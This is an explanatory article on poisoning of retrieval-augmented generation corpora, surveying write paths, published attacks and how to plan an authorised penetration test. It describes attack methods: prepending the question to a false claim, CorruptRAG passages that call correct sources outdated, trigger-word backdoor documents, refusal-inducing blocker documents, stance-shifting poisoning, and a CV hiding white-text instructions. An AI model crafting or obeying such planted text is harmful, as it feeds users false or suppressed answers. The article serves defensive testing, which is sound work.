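# Testing RAG Knowledge Bases for Resistance to Poisoning, and Governing What They Contain

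## How a retrieval system works and who can write to its corpus

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of answering questions with a language model and a searchable collection of documents, called the corpus or knowledge base. For each question, software searches the corpus for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input before the model writes its answer. Companies use RAG to get answers from material that a general-purpose model was not trained on, such as an internal handbook, and to show readers where an answer came from. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method under this name, using a single copy of Wikipedia, cut into 21 million passages, as the corpus.

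Anyone who can add or edit a document in the corpus may be able to change the system's answers, and doing so on purpose is called corpus poisoning. The attacker does not need to touch the model or the prompt that the user sees. In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this the central problem of the field. A system's exposure depends first on how it picks passages and on who can put text where it will be picked.

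### From source file to answer

A hypothetical retailer keeps its returns policy as a PDF on a shared drive and runs an assistant that answers questions from staff and customers. Before the assistant can use the policy, a program has to copy the file from the drive and convert it to plain text, using character recognition if the pages are scans. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) advises keeping headings, timestamps and authorship as metadata at this point. Search works without this metadata, so the step is easy to skip, but a passage without its author and date is much harder to judge later.

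The program then splits the text into passages, also called chunks, which the system indexes and retrieves separately. Passage sizes vary. Lewis and colleagues used 100-word blocks with no overlap. A system for regulatory filings in *From Naive RAG to Deep Agentic Retrieval* (2026) uses 500 to 800 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The hosted service in OpenAI's *Retrieval* documentation defaults to 800 tokens with an overlap of 400 between neighbouring passages, so almost every sentence of a long file appears in two passages. One document can therefore take up more than one place in the search results.

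The next step is embedding, in which a neural network called an encoder converts each passage into a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. The encoder is trained to give texts with related meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The program stores the vectors in an index built for fast search. All of this happens before anyone asks a question.

When a question arrives, an encoder turns it into a vector as well, and the retriever compares that vector with those in the index. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, write the score of a text T for a question Q as

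S(Q, T) = sim(f(Q), g(T)),

where f and g are the encoders for questions and texts (sometimes the same one) and sim is a measure of similarity. A common choice is the cosine: multiply the two vectors number by number, add up the products, and divide by the product of the vectors' lengths. With only two numbers per vector, a question at (0.6, 0.8) and a passage at (0.8, 0.6) score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, while a passage at (1, 0) scores 0.6. All three vectors have length 1, so the division changes nothing.

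The retriever returns the k passages with the highest scores, the "top k". In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020), the source of the retriever that Lewis and colleagues used, k was usually between 20 and 100, out of 21 million passages. OpenAI's service returns at most 10 results unless the developer asks for more. Many systems add other steps. The regulatory system combines vector search with keyword matching and then has a second model re-rank the candidates, and OpenAI's service can rewrite the question automatically. These steps change which passages are selected, but the number selected is still limited.

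Finally, software joins the selected passages, the question and the system prompt (the owner's standing instructions to the model) into one input, and the model generates an answer from it. In the regulatory system, this input typically includes 15,000 to 25,000 tokens of retrieved text. A carefully built system also shows the sources beside the answer and logs what it retrieved.

### How one new passage displaces another

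The similarity score measures how close a passage is in meaning to the question, not whether the passage is true. OpenAI's documentation gives scores for the question "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence dating the first lunar landing to July 1969 scores 65%, although it shares no words with the question. A sentence about eating a moon cake shares the most words but scores 28%. If the first sentence gave the wrong year, it would presumably score about the same, since only one number would change.

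Suppose a customer asks the retailer's assistant how long buyers have to return a laptop, and k is 3. The true period is 30 days, but someone has recently added a short notice about laptop returns that lists it as 14 days. The scores below are invented.

| Passage | Score | Rank before the notice | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|
| New notice: laptop returns, 14 days | 0.81 | not in corpus | 1 |
| How to pack a laptop for return | 0.74 | 1 | 2 |
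| Refund methods for returned computers | 0.69 | 2 | 3 |
| Returns policy: all electronics, 30 days | 0.66 | 3 | 4, not retrieved |
| Laptop repairs under warranty | 0.58 | 4 | 5, not retrieved |

Before the change, the model received three passages, and the only return period in them was 30 days. Afterwards, the only return period it received was 14 days. Nobody edited or deleted the policy, and its score is still 0.66. An auditor who checked that the policy was in the corpus and up to date would find nothing wrong. The system no longer retrieves the policy because it covers all electronics, while the notice covers exactly what the customer asked about.

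Raising k to 4 would bring the policy back into the results, but the model would then have to choose between two conflicting periods. A minimum score would not help, since the notice scores highest. The notice could be an honest leftover from an old promotion, because the ranking does not take into account why a passage exists. Like this notice, an attacker's passage has to rank among the top k and lead the model to the wrong answer.

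### Influence without any change to the model

Training fixes a language model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Retrieval leaves them alone and changes the input. Lewis and colleagues made the dependence explicit in one version of their system, where the probability of an answer y to a question x is approximately

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z).

The sum runs over the top k passages z. The first factor is the retriever's weight for a passage, and the second is the probability that the model gives the answer with that passage in its input. A passage that ranks below k adds nothing to the sum, however accurate it is. Newer systems usually put all k passages in one prompt instead of summing separate results, but a passage ranked below k still has no effect on the answer.

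In the same paper, the researchers tested this directly by asking their system who held 82 world leadership posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. They ran it once with an index of Wikipedia from 2016 and once with an index from 2018, without retraining. The system named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 index, and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 index. With the wrong index, it named only 12% of the 2016 leaders and 4% of the 2018 leaders correctly. Lewis and colleagues presented this as an advantage and described the memory as "human-writable", because people can update the system by editing the index, but an attacker with write access can change its answers the same way.

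Those figures don't show how closely every model follows its corpus. The generator was small by present standards, with 400 million parameters, and the researchers had trained it to work with retrieved passages. It still sometimes drew on its own weights. On one set of questions, it correctly answered 11.8% of those for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. How much a document in the prompt influences the answer therefore depends on the model and on what else is in the prompt.

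### Who can write to the corpus

A write path is any route by which text can enter or change the corpus. In most company systems, the people who run the index write very little of what it holds. Microsoft's *Connectors overview* describes how its Copilot assistant takes in outside content. An administrator picks from more than 100 ready-made connectors, for services such as Confluence, Dropbox, Salesforce, ServiceNow, Zendesk and Jira, and supplies credentials. The synced connectors then check periodically for changes and update the index when content is added, edited or deleted. Everyone who can write in the connected systems can therefore change what the corpus contains.

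Permissions mostly control who can read an item, so they do not establish that its author had any authority to state company policy. Each item in Microsoft's index carries an access list, and users see only what they may open in the source system. Ranking does not solve this problem either, because Microsoft ranks results from connected systems equally with internal ones, by match to the query, freshness and the user's context. It counts a Word document on a file share, a Confluence page and a Jira ticket as one item each. A comment in a ticket can therefore compete with the official policy, and may have an advantage in the ranking if it is newer.

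The table lists the usual write paths, first for a company corpus and then for one that draws on the public web. A given company may have stricter controls on any of them.

| Write path | Who can put text in | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared drives | Staff and contractors with edit rights to a folder | The folder's owner, within defaults set by IT |
| Wikis | Anyone with edit rights, often most of the staff | The administrator of the wiki or of one space in it |
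| Uploads | Users of the application, including outsiders such as job applicants | The team that runs the upload form |
| Support tickets | Customers, anyone who can write to the help desk, and support staff | The support team, which can close a ticket but cannot choose what arrives |
| Supplier feeds | The supplier, and anyone able to alter the supplier's data | The supplier; the company decides only whether to accept the feed |
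| Direct access to the index | Developers, automated accounts, and anyone holding their credentials | The team that operates the index |
| Crawled pages with one publisher | The publisher, or someone who breaks into the site | The publisher; the corpus owner chooses which sites to crawl |
| Crawled pages open to editing, such as Wikipedia | Almost anyone, who may also change existing text | The site's editors and moderators |
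| Crawled forums, such as Reddit | Any account holder, who can add text but not alter other people's | The forum's moderators |

Some of these paths are open to more people than they appear to be. Pages in Confluence, a wiki product, are open to viewing or editing unless someone restricts them, according to Atlassian's *Confluence permissions structure*. Administrators can also give editing rights to people who have not logged in. Uploads can let outsiders add documents. *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, from the software security foundation OWASP, describes a hypothetical job applicant whose CV contains instructions in white text on a white background. The recruitment system indexes the CV, including the hidden text, and later recommends the applicant. The applicant needs no account or stolen password because the CV goes in through the form that every applicant uses.

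Researchers disagree about how realistic write access is. Zou and colleagues name three routes: malicious edits to Wikipedia, fake news or websites set up for crawlers to find, and a company insider. They cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) object that researchers studying RAG poisoning generally assume write access, which they consider often unrealistic for private or curated collections. The objection is fair where a few editors approve every document, but much weaker for a corpus that copies in a help-desk queue and an open wiki every night. Owners can tell which kind they have only by checking each write path.

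When a retrieval system searches the public web, outsiders can often add to what it retrieves. Zhang and colleagues studied deep-research agents, which run many web searches and write a report from the results, on 176 questions grouped into 11 topics. Pages with user-generated content made up 17 to 23% of the addresses that three open systems retrieved, and 12.1% of the citations in reports from Google's Gemini Deep Research. The same pages also appeared repeatedly. One of the open systems retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products. An outsider can find such pages by watching search results, and can often add to them with an ordinary account.

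### Benchmarks, penetration tests and red teams

Owners can choose among several kinds of test to find out whether any of this matters for their own system, but vendors use the names loosely. *Offensive Security for AI Systems* (2025) treats penetration testing and red-teaming as separate techniques, and a benchmark is different from both.

A benchmark is a fixed task with a scoring rule. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 research articles, says the score should support a claim about some wider phenomenon, and warns that it can mislead when the link between task and phenomenon is weak. For poisoning, a benchmark usually means a fixed set of documents, questions and poisoned passages. It lets an owner compare two retrievers, or check whether last month's update made the system less resistant, but it cannot reveal that customers' tickets flow into the index. *Towards Best Practices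 for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), similarly recommends automated benchmarks where time, expertise or money is short, but says they cannot meet every objective.

A penetration test examines one actual system. NIST's glossary gives several definitions of *penetration testing*, which broadly agree that assessors imitate real attacks, typically under specific constraints, and try to get around a system's security features. To test a corpus this way, assessors start from a real write path, such as an ordinary customer's right to open a ticket, and try to change an answer. A successful attack proves that the route exists, but a failed one shows only that these testers found no way through under these constraints and in the time they had.

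NIST's *red team* entry describes an authorised group that emulates an adversary against an organisation's defences, to demonstrate both the impact of successful attacks and what works for the defenders. An owner can learn from such an exercise whether anybody notices a wrong answer and finds the document behind it. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from Georgetown University's CSET, observes that people in AI now often use the term more narrowly, for attacks through prompts alone. A tester confined to the chat window never uses a write path, so a clean result is almost no evidence about poisoning. Before paying for a red-team exercise, the owner of a corpus should ask whether the testers may add documents.

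One kind of test is a poor substitute for another, even on the same application. NIST (2025) ran a pilot on ordinary chat applications and scored their risk on a scale up to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk. A travel planner scored 0.72 on a fixed set of prompts and 2.88 when human testers tried to break it. A meal planner scored higher on the fixed prompts (6.30) than with human testers (3.39).

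## What corpus poisoning is

Testers have to agree on what counts as success before they try to change an answer. Much of the research builds on the definition in Zou and colleagues' *PoisonedRAG*, in which an attacker picks a question and the answer they want, then adds texts to the corpus so that the system gives that answer.

### The formal definition

The definition starts with M target questions, Q₁ to Q_M, each paired with a target answer Rᵢ. In the paper's running example, the question is who the CEO of OpenAI is, and the target answer is Tim Cook. The attacker may add N texts per question (the poison budget) to the clean corpus D. With Γ standing for all the added texts together, the attacker chooses Γ to make this expression as large as possible:

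(1/M) · Σ 1[LLM(Qᵢ, E(Qᵢ, D ∪ Γ)) = Rᵢ]

Here E(Qᵢ, D ∪ Γ) is the set of k passages the retriever returns from the enlarged corpus, and LLM(…) is the answer the model generates from them. The term 1[…] equals 1 when that answer is the target answer and 0 otherwise. The expression is therefore the share of target questions on which the attack works, which researchers call the attack success rate (ASR).

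The attacker in this definition cannot read the corpus or send questions to the model. In the "black-box" version, the attacker does not know the retriever either. In the "white-box" version, the attacker has the retriever's parameters, which anyone can get if the company uses a publicly available retriever.

The formula covers only attacks that add texts, so every correct passage stays in the corpus. Someone with edit rights to a wiki can overwrite the correct sentence, which may leave nothing to contradict the false one. Testers who only add documents will underestimate what that person could do.

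The equals sign is a simplification too, because an answer can contain the words "Tim Cook" while denying that he runs OpenAI. *ToxicRAG* (2026), which allows the attacker one document per question, judges answers by meaning and counts a success only when the answer asserts the target claim.

### The retrieval and generation conditions

Zou and colleagues use the formula to derive two conditions for each added text. The retrieval condition is that the text ranks among the top k for the target question. The generation condition is that the model gives the target answer when this text is the only one in its prompt. A real prompt usually contains other passages too, but they reason that a text that works alone is also more likely to work alongside others.

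Meeting one condition can make the other harder to meet. A copy of the question should rank near the top because it matches exactly, but it contains no answer. A passage that argues well for a false answer may not be similar enough to the question to be retrieved. The researchers compared several kinds of text on 100 target questions from Natural Questions, a standard question set with a Wikipedia corpus. They added five texts per question, the retriever returned five passages, and Google's PaLM 2 wrote the answers.

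| Added texts | Share of them retrieved | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The question itself | 100% | 3% |
| Nonsense text, optimised for the retriever | 99% | 1% |
| Text optimised only to steer the model | 0% | 2% |
| A false claim in plain prose | 48% | 69% |
| The question followed by the false claim | 96% | 97% |

The plain false claims are ordinary disinformation. About half of them missed the top five, but those that got in often changed the answer. PoisonedRAG builds each poisoned text from two parts, one for each condition. The first part resembles the question, or in the simplest version repeats it, and the second states the false claim. Repeating the question improves the text's ranking without contradicting the claim.

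An attacker who knows the retriever can tune the first part word by word, but the conditions can then conflict again. On another question set, MS-MARCO, tuning increased the retrieval rate of poisoned texts from 89% to 94%. But with LLaMA-2-13B, one of the eight models, the attack's success rate fell from 91% to 74%. The researchers suspect that changing the words damages the text's meaning slightly.

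How much the conditions conflict also depends on the questions. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article, the plain false claims filled 99% of the retrieval slots and succeeded every time. Perhaps those questions name so many people and places that any claim about them is bound to sound similar. Testers should log what the retriever returned, because a failed attack can mean either that the text never reached the model or that the model received it and still answered correctly.

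Poisoned texts of this kind also rarely affect answers to other questions. In the black-box setting, 0.3% of 1,000 untargeted questions retrieved a poisoned text, and none of the answers changed. An owner who checks accuracy on a random sample of questions would probably see nothing unusual.

### From nonsense passages to a single text

The term "corpus poisoning" comes from *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, in which Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) attacked search systems. They took a random passage from the corpus and replaced its words one at a time, keeping changes that brought it closer to a set of sample questions. Each finished passage was 50 tokens of unnatural text. An attack succeeded if at least one such passage appeared in the top 20 results for a question the attacker had never seen. With a retriever called Contriever, adding ten passages to a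 corpus of 2.6 million was enough to succeed on 98.1% of the questions. With a version of the retriever from *Dense Passage Retrieval*, 50 passages succeeded on only 18.8%. The success rate was 0% against BM25, a standard form of keyword search.

Those experiments didn't use a language model to write answers, so they could show only that the passages ranked highly. When Zou and colleagues passed such text on to a model, the text almost always reached the prompt but almost never produced the target answer (second row of the table above). In a step towards targeted content, Zhong and colleagues began each passage with a fixed sentence about a government conspiracy and optimised only the rest. Ten of these passages reached the top 20 for 59.6% of questions, so a person reading the search results would soon have seen the message.

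Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, repeated the work and largely confirmed it. Some figures did not match. For one retriever, they measured 48.4% where the original paper reported 0.5%, which they suspect is a typing error. They also found that the attack is weaker against newer retrievers, and that passages optimised for one retriever work poorly against another.

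PoisonedRAG added what had been missing, text that changes the model's answer. Its best-known result, the 97% in the table, came from adding five poisoned texts per question to a corpus of 2,681,468 texts. This is less surprising than the size of the corpus suggests, because the model received only five passages per question, and on average nearly all five were poisoned. The experiment mainly showed how PaLM 2 answers when almost everything in its prompt supports the same false claim.

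Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) objected in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that an attacker can seldom add so many texts, and that a large number is easier to detect. They examined 50 questions from Natural Questions without any attack and found that, for most, fewer than three of the top five passages supported the correct answer, so five poisoned texts easily outnumber the correct ones. When they limited PoisonedRAG to one text per question, it succeeded 69% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 52% with GPT-4o.

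Their own attack, CorruptRAG, also uses one text, and it works by discrediting the others. The attacker has to know the correct answer, which is easy to get by asking the system beforehand. Besides repeating the question, the text says that sources giving the correct answer are out of date and that recent data confirm the target answer. In the retailer's case, it would say that the 30-day policy has been replaced and that 14 days is the current rule. This exploits models' tendency to favour recent information. The attack succeeded on 97% of questions with GPT-4o-mini and 89% with GPT-4o.

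One of their tests supports this explanation. When the researchers supplied additional correct passages, the success rate of single-text PoisonedRAG fell from 69% to 14%, but CorruptRAG's only fell from 97% to 80%. Additional correct passages outweigh a false claim, but they are less effective when the poisoned text has already given the model a reason to disregard them. A second version of CorruptRAG uses a language model to rewrite the text as coherent prose, so that it can also affect related questions the attacker did not target.

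All of these scores are out of date, because PaLM 2 and GPT-4o are several generations behind the models of late 2026. They also come from short factual questions with a single right answer. *TRIS* (2026) still summarizes PoisonedRAG as achieving more than 90% success with five texts per question. That is true of the systems in the original paper, but it is not a reliable forecast for a system built this year.

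### What attackers want

Some attackers want something other than a particular false answer. Xu and colleagues sort attacks by the security property they violate. An attack violates integrity when the system gives or acts on content the attacker chose, availability when the system fails to answer legitimate questions, and confidentiality when it reveals protected text. They separately record whether the attacker targets a fixed list of questions or a family of questions that nobody can list in advance.

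An attacker can suppress an answer by getting the model to refuse. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) calls this jamming and does it with a single "blocker" document per question. The correct passages are still in the prompt, usually in the majority, but the model replies that it lacks information or that answering would be unsafe. A business might do this to keep bad reviews out of AI-written summaries, or an employee might do it to hide customer complaints. Refusals are harder to notice than false answers because models refuse routinely and a refusal contains no claim to check. Models with higher safety scores tended to be more vulnerable, which makes sense because the attack relies on a model's readiness to decline.

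*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) treats such denial-of-service attacks as a separate class. Some contain an explicit instruction to refuse, while others cause a refusal without one. A tester who looks only for false answers would record a successful refusal attack as a failed attack.

Some attacks stay inactive until a particular word appears in the question. *Phantom* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2024) describes single documents that the retriever returns only when the question contains a chosen trigger, such as a brand or person's name, whatever else the question says. Depending on what the attacker chose, the document can then make the model refuse to answer, express a hostile opinion of the brand, produce insults, or disclose other retrieved passages. Testers whose questions never include the trigger will not find the document, however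 many they ask.

Other attackers want to change the stance of a system's answers. *FlippedRAG* (2025) used poisoned documents to push answers on controversial topics toward support or opposition, and the views of people who read the answers moved measurably in the same direction. *Topic-FlipRAG* (2025) extended this to many questions on one topic. Its effect varied by subject, and education was the hardest area to shift.

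*DiscourseFlip* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the broadest version. To spread the view that AI shares are a bubble, an attacker would influence answers about Microsoft's shares, returns on investment and the dot-com crash, but not answers to the bubble question itself. Each answer can look reasonable by itself. Because the attack has no single target answer, the researchers score the stance of every answer as 0, 1 or 2 and measure the average distance from the attacker's preferred end of the scale. In their user study, 51% of participants moved towards the intended view, and more than 85% either noticed no manipulation or were wrong about its target.

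Gong and colleagues report that their attack needs 6.8 documents per 100 questions, against 500 for PoisonedRAG. The comparison favours their method, since shifting a stance is probably easier than producing one specific falsehood. Few defence studies address attacks this broad. In the research that Xu and colleagues reviewed, 31 of the 64 attack studies had open-ended targets, compared with 2 of the 56 defence studies, though some of the 31 involved data theft without any poisoning.

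### Training data and hidden instructions

The word "poisoning" is older than RAG and usually refers to training. NIST (2025) defines data poisoning as tampering with a model's training data, and model poisoning as supplying a model that is already compromised. The effects of both are in the model's weights, and NIST notes that such hidden behaviour can survive further training. Corpus poisoning doesn't change the weights, so removing the poisoned passage from the index removes its influence on new searches. One false web page could poison both a model and a corpus if a developer trained the model on it and a company indexed it.

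*Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) separates test-time backdoors, in which a document surfaces only when a trigger appears, from training-time backdoors, in which the attacker builds the triggered behaviour into the retriever or the generator. Cleaning the corpus would not remove a training-time backdoor.

Researchers disagree about whether corpus poisoning is a form of indirect prompt injection, in which instructions are hidden in retrieved text. Zou and colleagues distinguish their attack from prompt injection because it gives the model false information rather than a command. Shafran and colleagues call RAG poisoning an instance of indirect prompt injection, with the added difficulty that the text has to be retrieved first. These positions are fairly easy to reconcile, because corpus poisoning refers to how a text reaches the model and prompt injection refers to what the text does there.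 The job applicant's CV with hidden white text is an example of both.

The difference between a command and a claim still matters for defence. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested a language-model-based detector that caught 95% of passages containing explicit instructions but only 10% of CorruptRAG's passages. A defence against prompt injection may therefore do almost nothing against a plain false statement.

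According to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, OWASP's 2026 list has separate entries for prompt injection, data and model poisoning, misinformation, and vector and embedding weaknesses. A poisoned passage could fall under any of the four, so a company that gives each entry to a different team should decide explicitly which team is responsible for the corpus.

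### Hard cases and the question of intent

An attacker who poisons a corpus changes the system's answers in a way that the corpus owner has not agreed to and would not accept. This lack of authority separates the attacker from the retailer's own staff, who also change answers deliberately when they correct the returns policy. The formal definition excludes the staff only by calling the person who makes the change an attacker. Four cases at the retailer show how well the distinction based on authority works.

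**An outdated policy.** The retailer once allowed 60 days for returns, and the old file is still in the index. If the retriever returns it and the assistant answers "60 days", both of Zou and colleagues' conditions hold, but nobody has attacked the knowledge base. The file was correct when someone added it. If the retailer had deleted the file and a customer with access restored it to get a late refund, the same text would be poison.

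Legitimate updates can also look like attacks. A real notice about the change to 30 days would describe pages listing 60 as out of date, and a CorruptRAG text makes the same claim about the pages it contradicts. The owner cannot tell from the wording which notice is real, so they have to know who issued it.

Suppose a supplier's product page praises a laptop in sentences that are all true but omits its poor battery, and the assistant then recommends the laptop. The page is poisoning if the supplier designed it to steer the assistant in a way that the retailer had not accepted. The attack by Gong and colleagues relied partly on real facts, so a page can be poisoning even if everything on it is true. A wish to persuade is not enough to make it poisoning, because all advertising would then qualify.

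In practice, that line is hard to draw. Companies already write pages to rank well in search engines, and Zhong and colleagues expected corpus poisoning to become a new tool for illicit search optimisation. The retailer would do better to state in its supplier terms what a product page may contain than to argue about motives afterwards.

A humour site publishes a satirical article saying that the retailer now accepts returns only at midnight. Human readers can tell it is a joke from the site's name, but a passage taken from the middle of the article may not include that name. The person who poisons the corpus is whoever uploads the article expecting the assistant to repeat it as fact, not the writer who published it as a joke.

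An employee updating the wiki page on laptop returns mistakenly types 14 instead of the 30 in the policy. The resulting passage may be identical to one an attacker would write, in which case it gets the same score and customers get the same wrong answer.

This last case raises the question of whether the definition should require intent. OWASP says data poisoning can happen unintentionally, and there is a good argument for that view. The harm to the customer does not depend on the writer's motive, and owners can rarely prove a motive anyway. If they had to prove one before acting, false passages would stay in the index while people argued about it.

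The argument for keeping intent in the definition is that attackers behave differently from people who make mistakes. Attackers choose questions where a wrong answer benefits them, write text to rank highly for those questions, and can revise it if it fails. Honest mistakes are not optimised for anything. An attack's success rate is therefore not an estimate of how often ordinary errors reach users, and a low error rate in daily use does not show that a system would withstand an attack.

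On balance, the definition of the attack should include intent, but the decision to remove a passage should not depend on it. The wrong return period should come out of the index the day someone finds it, whoever typed it. Intent matters in the investigation that follows. An employee who mistyped a number only needs to be told, but an attacker may have written other passages from the same account and may well try again.

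## Planning and running a penetration test of a knowledge base

The results of a penetration test depend on which attacker the tester plays. Two careful tests of the same assistant can give very different success rates if one tester uses a customer's account and the other uses an administrator's. Before anyone writes a test document, the owner and the tester should therefore agree on a threat model, a written description of what the attacker knows and can do.

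### Choosing the attacker

The threat model starts with the write paths the tester may use. OWASP's *AI security testing* advises testers to add or edit documents through access that an attacker could realistically have, such as a wiki edit, a shared-drive upload, a ticket comment or a crawled page. A result applies only to the paths tested, so if the retailer's testers fail to get anything in through support tickets, its supplier feeds may still be vulnerable. OWASP counts an untested ingestion path as a finding, so the plan should list every path, including those the testers will not test.

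An attacker may also take over a source that the owner already trusts. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026), which studies corpora that continuously take in new documents, allows for this. Its attacker supplies 0.1% to 5% of incoming items and succeeds if the system retrieves one of them for a target question before the owner contains it. The study cites a case in which an insider with valid signing credentials did as well against a check on documents' origin as against no defence. Testing from a newly created account shows whether strangers can get text into the corpus, while testing from a supplier's real account shows whether anything still protects the corpus when a trusted account is misused.

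Testers also need to decide what the attacker knows about the retriever and the model. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) distinguishes an attacker who can tune text on open models similar to the target's from one who can see only the re-ranking model's scores. *Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who cannot query the system at all. If a tester with so little knowledge succeeds, any outsider with the same write path probably could too, but a failure is weak evidence of safety. Failure by a well-informed tester is stronger evidence, though not proof, because texts tuned to the retriever sometimes worked less well than plain ones in Zou and colleagues' experiments. A well-informed tester should therefore try both.

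In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the poison budget by adding one, three or five documents per question to SciFact, a public collection of 5,183 scientific documents with 300 questions. Each added document contained the full question. The ranking score in the table runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents are near the top.

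| Documents added per question | Questions with an added document in the top ten | Ranking score | Questions with a relevant document still in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.465 | 66.3% |
| 1 | 100% | 0.328 | 64.7% |
| 3 | 100% | 0.232 | 59.3% |
| 5 | 100% | 0.183 | 54.7% |

A single test document reached the top ten every time, so adding more could not raise that rate, but it did push relevant documents down the list or out of it. A tester who records only whether a test document appeared would conclude that adding more makes no difference, even though the model receives less of the correct evidence each time. Sung and colleagues tested only retrieval, so their figures don't show how often a model would have repeated a false claim.

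The attack's success also depends on how much the attacker knows about the questions in advance. For each of 162 longer questions, Sung and colleagues built five added documents around two randomly chosen words from the question, about a fifth of its meaningful words. At least one of the five still reached the top ten for 39.5% of these questions. With four words, the figure was 89.5%. In a second collection, NFCorpus, two words covered all the meaningful words in 57.6% of the questions. People often type short questions into a workplace assistant, so an attacker who guesses the topic may know most of the question.

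The exact wording of a user's question is harder to guess. Hu and colleagues found that even slight rephrasing could halve the effectiveness of published attacks. One tester should therefore write the poisoned documents using one version of each question, and a colleague should reword the question when testing. If both use the same wording, the result covers only users who phrase the question as the attacker expected. A fixed list of questions cannot measure an attack on a whole topic. For that, Xu and colleagues recommend measuring the total effect over many questions, such as a shift in stance or a rise in refusals.

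### Authorisation and an isolated copy

The Penetration Testing Execution Standard's *Pre-engagement Interactions* distinguishes the scope (what to test) from the rules of engagement (how to test it). It warns that testers who neglect this preparation can face a growing workload, dissatisfied customers and legal trouble. For a test of a corpus, the written authorisation should name the accounts and write paths the testers may use, the dates, the maximum number of test documents, and the person to call if one turns up in the live system.

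NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), which covers security tests in general, says an organisation's policy should set out who approves and who carries out assessments. It also warns of a conflict of interest when the same person runs a test and is responsible for fixing what it finds. The administrator who approves wiki pages for the index should therefore not also test whether bad pages get through.

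Owners can authorise tests only on systems they control. The retailer has no right to let anyone plant a false statement on Wikipedia or in a public forum, even briefly. Its testers can instead put a page on their own website and add that site to the crawler's list. A test through a supplier's feed also needs the supplier's written consent.

The test should normally run on a copy of the system that real users cannot reach. NIST suggests considering a non-production system when a test could interrupt service or expose personal data, and replacing the personal data with invented data. NIST also cautions that test and live systems usually differ in some way, which can cause testers to miss vulnerabilities. Corpus size can be one such difference. A test document that has to outrank 500 passages will do better than one that has to outrank 500,000, so the copy should hold the whole corpus. It also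 needs the live system's passage length, encoder, value of k, filters, model version and system prompt. The testers should cut the copy's connections to email and to any tool that could change live data.

Human reviewers are the hardest part of the system to copy for a test. If people normally approve new documents, the same people should see the test documents in their ordinary queue, without knowing which ones are tests. Their manager must agree to this beforehand. Reviewers who have heard that a test is under way will check more carefully than usual, which will make the system seem better protected than it is.

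### Questions, baseline and test documents

Testers should choose questions by the harm a wrong answer could do, because a random sample of everyday questions would mostly test answers that no attacker cares about. In a staff-policy assistant, a wrong opening time for the canteen is a nuisance, but a wrong procedure for changing the account that receives someone's salary could cost that person a month's pay. OWASP gives the example of a user getting a car dealer's chatbot to quote a price that might be legally binding. Questions whose correct answer appears in only one document are also worth including, because they lack the protection of additional correct passages, which greatly weakened the simplest single-text attack in the experiments by Zhang, Chen and colleagues.

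The testers then ask every question on the clean copy and save the answers, the retrieved passages and the refusals. Some answers will already be wrong, and without this baseline the testers would attribute those errors to the documents they planted. They should ask each question several times, because models and search indexes can return different results for the same question.

The baseline also shows how much a defence harms ordinary search. Sung and colleagues tried a rule that rejected any search result containing too many of the question's words. In a test where the attacker knew four words of each question, a strict setting cut the share of SciFact questions with an added document in the top ten to 5.3%. But on the clean corpus, it reduced the ranking score from 0.465 to 0.082, because relevant documents contain the question's words too. To check for similar harm in the admission process,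 testers should submit some ordinary, accurate documents along with the false ones, since a process that refuses everything would also block every attack.

Each test document makes a false claim that the testers can recognise later. A specific value that appears nowhere else in the corpus, such as an unusual number of days, works well because an answer that contains it almost certainly came from the test. The document should contain no working links, real contact details, personal data or instructions to readers. It also needs a mark that lets the testers find it again, such as a meaningless reference number. A visible label like "security test" would reveal the test to reviewers and might lead the model to ignore the document.

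The full record belongs in a register outside the corpus and should include the file's digital fingerprint, the account used, the time of submission, the target question and the target answer. Some test documents should be long enough for the system to split them. Hu and colleagues found that splitting weakens published attacks, because the sentence that matches the question and the sentence with the false claim can end up in different passages. Splitting can also separate the claim from the reference number, so the number should appear in several places in long documents.

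### Submission, checks and removal

The testers submit each document as the imagined attacker would and wait for the normal synchronisation. They should load the documents in small batches so that test documents don't interfere with one another. When Sung and colleagues put five documents for every NFCorpus question into one corpus, the 1,615 additions made up 31% of it. With one retriever, documents written for a given question reached its top ten results 80.5% of the time, but at least one added document, written for any question, did so 96.6% of the time. On average, seven of the ten results were additions. Few attackers could fill that much of a corpus.

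After each batch, the testers check whether the document's passages are in the index. If they are missing, the testers should be able to find out from the logs who or what stopped them. The testers ask the target question and look at what the retriever returned only after this check. OWASP recommends confirming that a test document appears in the search results before testing whether the model acts on it.

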